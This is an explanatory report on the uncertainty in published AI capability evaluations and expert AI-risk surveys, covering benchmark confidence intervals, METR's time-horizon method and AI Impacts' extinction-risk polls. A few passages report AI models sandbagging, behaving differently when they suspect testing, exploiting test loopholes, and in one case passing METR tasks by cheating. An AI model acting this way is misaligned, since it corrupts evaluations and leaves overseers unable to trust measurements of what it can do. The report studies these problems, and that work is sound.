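# Publishing uncertain AI capability evaluations and expert surveys on AI risk: restriction, reporting standards and the example of opinion polls

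## Evaluations, expert surveys and what it means to publish an uncertain number

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, with the result reported as a number or a finding. In an expert risk survey, researchers or forecasters estimate probabilities or dates, such as the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century or the year by which machines will do most human work. Many of the figures that newspapers, companies and governments quote about AI's power and danger come from one or the other. Both kinds of figure are uncertain, though for different reasons.

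The simplest capability evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, such as a hundred science questions, that evaluators use to compare systems. The evaluator puts each question to the model, checks the answer against a key and reports the share of correct answers. If there is no key, as with an essay or a plan, a human or a second language model grades the answer against written criteria. More elaborate tests give an AI agent (a system that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) a job such as repairing a program. METR, a non-profit evaluator, converts results from such tests into a "time horizon", a task length measured in human working time.

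An expert survey can be run without an AI system. Its organisers send questions to a chosen group of experts and report a summary of the answers, often the median. If the median answer to a question about the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, that figure summarises the respondents' opinions, and the actual probability may be different. Later events can hardly show whether 5 per cent was right, because the catastrophe will either happen or not.

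### Who produces the figures and who acts on them

Developers test their own models and publish selected results. They know most about their systems, but they also have a commercial interest in how the results look. Outside evaluators such as METR work with whatever access the developer grants. Governments have set up their own testing institutes, partly because a state body can bring national security expertise to the job, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out. Ten of these governments, counting the European Union as one, belong to a network formed in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Surveys come mostly from research groups. AI Impacts polls machine-learning researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute supplied some of the forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*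 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written for governments.

Some evaluation results have direct consequences. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. In these documents, developers promise certain safeguards if their models reach certain levels of capability. Under the OpenAI framework they summarise, a "High" rating requires security controls, and a "Critical" rating requires halting development until the controls meet a stricter standard. Inconclusive results can also have consequences. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

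Evaluation reports also have readers outside the laboratory. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the American standards institute, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of these reports. Few of them will rerun the test, so they have only the published number and whatever its publisher chose to report with it.

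### A score of 83 out of 100

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The score of 83 per cent is a point estimate, a single best guess. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for this case as 74 to 89 per cent. The interval shows how far the score could move if the evaluator drew another hundred questions of the same kind. More exactly, if evaluators repeated the exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on such questions.

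The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 3.8 percentage points for p = 0.83 and n = 100. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors each way runs from roughly 76% to 90%. Wilson's formula, a common refinement, gives 74% to 89%.

If a rival model scores 87 on the same test, its interval runs from about 79 to 92, and most of that range overlaps with the first model's. Overlap alone does not prove that two models are equal, so a careful evaluator computes an interval for the difference between their scores. If each model answered a different hundred questions, the interval for the 4-point gap runs from about −6 to +14, so the lower-scoring model may well be the better one. If both answered the same hundred, the comparison can be more precise, but not precise enough to settle which is better. Even in the case most favourable to the rival, where it correctly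 answers all 83 questions the first model got right and four more, the gap could be chance. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight. To measure a score near 83 to within 2 points either way, the evaluator would need about 1,400 questions.

The right interval depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only the model's inconsistency from one run to the next. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also reflects the error from sampling the questions. After running 22 models through three benchmarks, NIST notes that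 some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A result can therefore show that model B beat model A on a test without establishing the claim headlines usually make, that B is better at that sort of question.

A single score can also hide different patterns of error. In NIST's data, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two tasks, reading small tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question, but some questions were much harder for them than others. The fallacy questions differed less in difficulty, and the models' results varied more between attempts at the same question. Someone choosing a model for repeated work would want to know which pattern lay behind the score. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation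 results in AI*, had already complained that aggregate metrics and lack of access to results limit understanding.

### What the interval leaves out

Total error covers every way a figure can be wrong, including wording, selection and method as well as chance in sampling. Survey statisticians measure it by mean squared error, which is variance plus the square of bias. Variance is how much the figure changes from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, which a larger sample does not reduce. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only variance.

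Opinion polls show how much uncertainty a stated margin of error can leave out. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examine a New York Times/Siena poll of 1,532 registered voters with a stated margin of plus or minus 2.8 points. The pollsters had tried to reach more than 113,000 people, so only about 1.4 per cent had answered. The stated margin covers chance in drawing the sample, but not the possibility that people who answer pollsters vote differently from people who don't. If the pollster knew nothing about the 98.6 per cent who did not answer, Dominitz and Manski's formula would give a total margin of about 49 points either way. This is a deliberate worst case, and they show how partial knowledge of the non-respondents narrows it.

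The questions in an evaluation, like the voters sampled in a poll, can be unrepresentative. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to. Multiple-choice formats, for instance, let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on developers' usual benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models.

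Contamination is the leak of test questions into a model's training data. If 20 of the 100 questions had leaked and the model had memorised every answer, it would have answered only 63 of the other 80 correctly. That is 79 per cent, which is the better guess at how it would do on new questions, but the published interval would still centre on 83 per cent.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, more reasoning time or more suitable settings. An evaluator who does too little of it will usually underestimate the model's ability, but one who tunes the prompts on the same questions that decide the score will overestimate it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends splitting the questions, with 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and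 20 to 30 per cent held back for the final score, as a rule of thumb. The split reduces bias, but it increases the variance of the final score, which matters most on a small test. If the final score rests on 25 questions and the model gets 21 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 94 per cent.

Test scores can also be wrong because models exploit loopholes in a test or behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Some of these errors raise a score and others lower it, so an evaluator who does not know their sizes cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low. This has not become easier as models have become more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities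 are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*The total survey error framework*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides total error into errors of representation and errors of measurement. In an expert survey, errors of representation concern who received the questions and who answered them, while errors of measurement concern how respondents understood the questions and how the format influenced their answers. Expert surveys also have a problem that election polls largely avoid, because voters are the authorities on how they mean to vote, but AI researchers have no such authority on whether AI will cause a disaster. Even a flawless survey of every researcher would report beliefs that might be mistaken.

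In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI had sped up the developer Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used a benchmark index to calculate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was about double, with a wider possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the gain. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

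### Restriction, disclosure duties and custom

Proposals for handling uncertain figures often conflate three measures. Restriction keeps all or part of a result from the public, by law, contract or the choice of whoever holds it. A disclosure duty allows publication only if certain facts accompany the result. Professional custom lets practitioners decide whether to publish and which facts to include. They may write down good practice for one another but cannot compel anyone to follow it.

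Under a restriction, the public never learns the score of 83, or learns only that the model passed. Under a disclosure duty, the developer may announce the score only with the number of questions and the interval of 74 to 89, and somebody has the power to act if it leaves either out. Under custom, conscientious developers report the interval, but careless ones who leave it out risk only criticism from colleagues.

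Most current standards for reporting AI evaluations are conventions. NIST describes its practices as voluntary, and the Canadian institute only proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Binding rules have begun to appear, but they cover different things. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reports, but no general rule about what must be reported alongside a benchmark score.

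The boundaries between custom, duty and restriction can blur. A law can turn a custom into a duty by adopting its checklist, and a duty that is hard enough to meet will keep some results out of print, as a restriction would. The distinctions still matter because an argument for one measure often doesn't support another. Readers misunderstand a bare 83, which is a reason to print the interval, but showing that they would be better off without the number takes a further argument.

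### Uncertain results and hazardous results

Whether a figure is unreliable is a separate question from whether it is dangerous to publish, though the two are easily confused. A score on a science quiz may have a very wide interval and do no harm to anyone. A method for getting past a model's safeguards that works nineteen times in twenty is about as well established as anything in the field, but publishing it would give criminals a reliable tool, and the more certain the result, the greater the harm.

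The Canadian institute recommends openness by default, but it would have evaluators withhold data sets with details of weapons or cyberattacks, and findings from adversarial testing that could help an attacker. It would also have them keep a large part of many test sets secret, so that the questions cannot leak into training data and the scores are worth publishing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme built on that principle, in which models first receive the test data during the evaluation. The institute lists uncertainty as something to disclose, not as a reason for withholding.

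The Anthropic assessment divided its contents in much the same way. The published version gave the uncertain estimates with their ranges but left out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and said that it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the hazardous or commercially sensitive material is more often part of a result than all of it. A finding that a model might help a novice make a pathogen contains no recipe, but the transcripts behind it may. Even specialists have not settled where to draw the line, and AISI lists the choice of what to share among the open questions from the Network's discussions with industry.

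The remaining problem is figures that are safe to publish but easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but may leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. Evaluations and expert surveys make up a large part of that thin evidence. Should anyone have the power to withhold these numbers because the public will take them for settled facts? Or should they be published under rules about what must accompany them, and if so, who should write and enforce those rules? Opinion polls offer a possible precedent, since they are also uncertain numbers on matters of public consequence and many countries already regulate their publication. The answer depends partly on how far that precedent applies to AI evaluations and expert forecasts.

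## How uncertain a capability estimate is: METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first plotted it against models' release dates in March 2025, and the chart of its rise became one of the most widely reproduced in AI. Estimating a time horizon takes two sets of measurements, one of people and one of models, and a fitted curve to join them, whereas a quiz score such as 83 out of 100 takes only one set. Each of these steps introduces error. METR publishes its data, so outsiders can recompute the figure and argue over the size of the errors.

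Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure that the hours in a time horizon describe the human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon does not work unattended for four hours, and when it succeeds it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

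The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, Witkin counts 66 one-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from the HCAST set that take about a minute to 30 hours, and 7 AI research problems that take at least eight hours. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. If several people succeed at one task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so two and eight hours give four hours rather than the ordinary average of five. It leaves out failed attempts. If nobody produced a usable time, a researcher estimates one. In their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite have no valid human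 measurement.

Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times. METR assumes that the success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. In the notation of METR's March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, the curve comes to

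p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best fit each model's results. Similar tasks belong to families, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times.

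### Claude Opus 4.5, worked through

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50 per cent the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80 per cent the bracket equals one quarter. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR's 50% horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The two values fix the slope:

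β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

With that slope, the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time a task's length doubles. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 43 per cent for an eight-hour task and 28 per cent for a 24-hour task.

METR thus read the 27 minutes off the same curve at a different success rate and did not measure them separately. The Decoder noted that the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models and concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because one slope has to describe both ends of the curve. METR pointed out in its January note that a model that improves on the long tasks it used to fail can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the better results on those tasks flatten the whole curve.

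The distortion also runs the other way. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This strictly improved the model's results, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This happened because a few failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the curve.

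The formula's estimates become too unreliable to use at success rates far from 50%. It gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, for example. METR wrote in its January note that it cannot fit horizons at 99% or above with its present tasks, and that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to do so.

### Where the interval comes from

METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates it by bootstrapping, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. A program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. It repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent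 of the recorded horizons.

The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, as recent fits suggest, that range covers about 14 months of progress. Kwa wrote in the January note that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

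The interval is so lopsided because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Estimating the length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the suite had few that Opus 4.5 failed. In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. The intervals for recent models narrowed considerably, and the point estimate for Opus 4.5 changed to 5 hours 20 minutes. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that the interval for that estimate ran from 5 hours to 66.

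### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap reshuffles tasks and attempts, but it takes the form of the curve and the human times as given. METR's March 2026 post estimates how much these and other choices matter:

| Source of error | Size | Does the interval allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | For recent models, 50% horizon up to 35% lower and 80% horizon up to 100% higher | No |
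| Tasks with public solutions | Dropping them changes most 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cuts that of Opus 4.6 by 40% | No |
| Noise in human times | For the strongest models, 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower (anywhere from 0 to 60%); 80% horizon perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) | No |
| Mistaken penalty in the fit, corrected in March 2026 | Correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% | No |

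The last row was a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026. Figures that journalists and forecasters had already quoted fell by as much as a fifth, although nobody had rerun any tests.

The shape of the curve is a matter of judgement. A logistic curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. METR tried about ten alternatives, some that allowed for such failures better and some that imposed no formula. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The curve that predicted best had the same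 slope for all models, which suggests that the slopes METR had estimated for individual models were partly noise.

A few long tasks can change a time horizon estimate considerably. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the handful of AI research problems in the suite, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR thinks it more likely that the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem than that it had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

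Human times are the input METR trusts least. By its analysis, 80 per cent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. This noise biases the top of the range, because the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so the estimated horizon is too long for a model that passes them. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6 this gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, depending on the curve used, and just over 5 hours on private tasks alone.

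All of these figures lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, which METR finds somewhat reassuring, but they are in its lowest part. A reader who takes the interval to mean that the true value is equally likely to be above or below 12 hours would be misled, because most of the corrections METR considered for this model would lower the estimate.

Witkin argues that the human times are biased as well as noisy. The timed workers were few, perhaps three per task, and came mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work earned more. Bonuses for speed and success weaken this last point, although only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. His best evidence, from METR's own paper, is that on a set of issues from METR's code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the timed outsiders.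 A five-hour task may therefore be a one-hour task for the person who would normally do it. The outsiders' times are relevant to someone hiring a contractor who has never seen the code, but they are far too long for a company wondering whether a model can replace its own specialists.

### Cheating and the end of the suite

By May 2026 the models had become too capable for the enlarged suite to measure reliably. METR warned on its page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

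In June METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had passed some tasks by cheating instead of doing the work. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a wider spread than the whole interval for Opus 4.5. A bootstrap does not capture this uncertainty, because it resamples runs that have already been scored. The two larger values are also far beyond the suite's longest task, which takes a person no more than 30 hours, so they are extrapolations that assume the curve keeps its shape. METR did not consider the figures robust.

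The suite clearly needed longer tasks, and METR added them in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, two weeks after METR's redacted report on Anthropic. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other new models can do tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The older chart showed a doubling about every four months, so a partly new set of tasks gave nearly the same rate.

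Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Estimated times are less reliable than measured ones, and if the new estimates are no better than METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Averaging over many tasks would reduce the random part of that error, but not a general tendency to guess too high.

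METR also tested models on work that a program can't grade. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week applies to tasks with checkable answers, and these results are a reason not to extend it to the rest of a researcher's job.

### What survives reanalysis

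Errors that make a single model's horizon unreliable can have almost no effect on the trend. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be double its true value. On a logarithmic chart the whole line would move up but keep its slope, so the doubling time would be the same. Models would reach any given horizon one doubling time later than the chart shows, which is about four months at the recent pace.

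Refitting the data supports this. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a reanalysis on a personal website, replaces METR's logistic curve with several others. The doubling time stays between 121 and 130 days for the 50% horizon and between 111 and 121 days for the 80% horizon, a variation of less than 10 per cent in each case. Individual models' horizons vary more. In METR's own refits, changing the curve could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by a third or double its 80% horizon.

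Witkin replies that the errors differ between tasks. Everyone needs a few seconds for a task of a few seconds, but a specialist may finish a long task much faster than other people. If so, METR has overestimated the length of its long tasks, and the true trend line is shallower. The objection is sound, but its effect is probably limited. METR's January note gives the range of task lengths as roughly a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the shortest tasks have the right length, the longest are five times too long and the error grows steadily in between, about 11 doublings remain and the doubling time becomes about a fifth longer. If the longest tasks were 18 times too long, the extreme of METR's own comparison, a doubling time of four months would become nearly six, but growth would still be exponential.

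The evidence that growth has recently speeded up is weaker. On METR's January 2026 figures, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The recent estimates depend on the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a consistent error in estimating their length could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Lee similarly says that Opus 4.6's position above the earlier trend line might be a statistical artefact.

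Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend and ask what the hours on the vertical axis mean. They use item-response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the same record of passes and failures. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replace the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data.

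The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, tasks that take a person two minutes are about as hard as tasks that take a person half an hour. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The spline-based estimates predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 measures. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new values fell outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era.

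They also found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. If attempts were independent, as is usually assumed, the figure would be about 60 per cent. An evaluator therefore learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from eight different tasks. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to hours, the rescaled values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

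In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fits four reasonable models that match the data equally well and "agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future". Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tested. According to Kwa, changing one parameter in the AI Futures timelines model can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter sets how far growth departs from a plain exponential, and there is little data for estimating it.

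Success rates on real work are a further check on the level of METR's estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The 50 per cent point for this work would therefore be about three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company's data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself, and success ranged from 79 per cent on monitoring training runs to 25 per cent on writing code for serving models. But the success rate on the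 four-to-eight-hour tasks still more than doubled in seven months, so OpenAI's figures show the same direction of change as METR's, at a level many times lower.

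## What a survey of experts on AI risk measures

METR's time horizons are based on observed events, such as a person finishing a task in forty minutes or a program failing a run. An expert risk survey records only opinions, and readers may interpret its results in several ways. A result may describe what a profession believes, for instance how many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible. Many readers take it as an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and others as a guide to what worries researchers most. A person's estimate of a risk, the actual risk and the person's main worry can all differ. For example, an engineer may put the chance that a dam will fail this century at 1 in 50, be wrong by a factor of ten, and still worry mostly about next year's maintenance budget.

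Two large surveys of AI researchers, carried out within six months of each other in 2024, can seem contradictory if one overlooks that they asked different questions. In one, about half the respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more. In the other, about 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry.

### How AI Impacts asks

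The first of these figures comes from a survey series that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics, describes the method of the 2023 edition. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15 per cent of those invited, or 2,778 people, took part.

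To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to only a random subset of respondents. It also words some questions in several ways. Because it assigns the versions at random, clear differences between the answers to different versions are probably due to the wording.

The question about extinction has three versions. The first asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. The third is the first with a limit of 100 years. In a separate question, all respondents consider high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on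 humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the first and third versions and 10 per cent for the second. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that edition, reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on the question.

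AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5 per cent risk, whatever the wording. That lower bound does hold across all four questions, but the medians are inconsistent. The first version covers any such disaster caused by AI advances, including those in the second version, where people lose control of AI and perish. The first version's probability therefore can't be lower than the second's, yet its median was half as high. Naming a mechanism apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

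Survey answers about dates are far less consistent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, though it should be no later than the first, because machines that outdo people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Readers' idea of what the profession expects would therefore depend heavily on which date they saw.

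A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the two questions and showing the spread of individual answers. Analysed this way, half of the individual respondents' 50 per cent dates fall between about 2045 and some time after 2120.

### The edition of December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. AI Impacts describes this edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 edition had 1,198 more respondents. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian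 news site Portfolio.

The median answer to the first version of the extinction question rose from 5 per cent the year before to 10 per cent, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The median jumped because people answer in round numbers. If many respondents write 5 and many write 10, the median stays at 5 until the share answering 10 or more reaches half, and then it jumps. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 per cent. A headline saying that researchers' estimate of extinction risk had doubled would be accurate about the median but would exaggerate the change in opinion.

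The year by which respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042, from 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. The equivalent year for the automation of all occupations was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't fully know why the two dates are 56 years apart, though they think that different definitions and ways of asking play some part.

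The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. The survey therefore describes people who published at certain academic venues in 2023, a narrower group than "AI experts" that may leave out some of those who know the newest systems best.

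### Who answers

Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not take part in 2024. Of those who did, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Under Dominitz and Manski's worst-case treatment of polls, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4 per cent, if none of the non-participants would have put the risk that high, to about 96 per cent, if all of them would have.

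The survey may suffer from non-response bias, if researchers who fear AI were more likely to answer than their colleagues. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Most recipients could not have known from the invitation that the survey would mention extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and only the last of the three pages they could see mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end. Even if the 5 per cent who dropped out had been the least worried people, the median would still have been 5 per cent.

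AI Impacts also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3 per cent called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median on the extinction question was 5 per cent, as in the whole sample. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the figure. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, so years of interest seem to have changed people's estimates little. The 5 per cent may therefore be less a product of expertise than the kind of answer people give when they think something unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

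In 2023 women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected extreme outcomes, good or bad, less often, so their underrepresentation probably raises the published risk somewhat. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84 per cent of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates, so having too few of them probably lowers it.

Some critics of the survey were invited to take it and did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many took the perspective of people who fear existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts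 AI models, ignored the invitation because she gets too many requests from strangers. She suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard answer more often, and pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign on existential risk. Grace replied that most researchers' views on the matter are worth knowing, and that the money is largely used to pay respondents so that more of them answer.

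Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were just 5 per cent more likely than others to take part in 2024. Their true share of the invited researchers would then be slightly under half, and the median would fall to the next common answer, probably 5 per cent. A bias too small to detect could therefore account for the doubling of the median. Even if the researchers who see a higher risk were twice as likely to take part, about a third of those invited would still put the risk at 10 per cent or more. So the exact median is sensitive to small biases, but the finding that a large minority sees a substantial risk is fairly robust.

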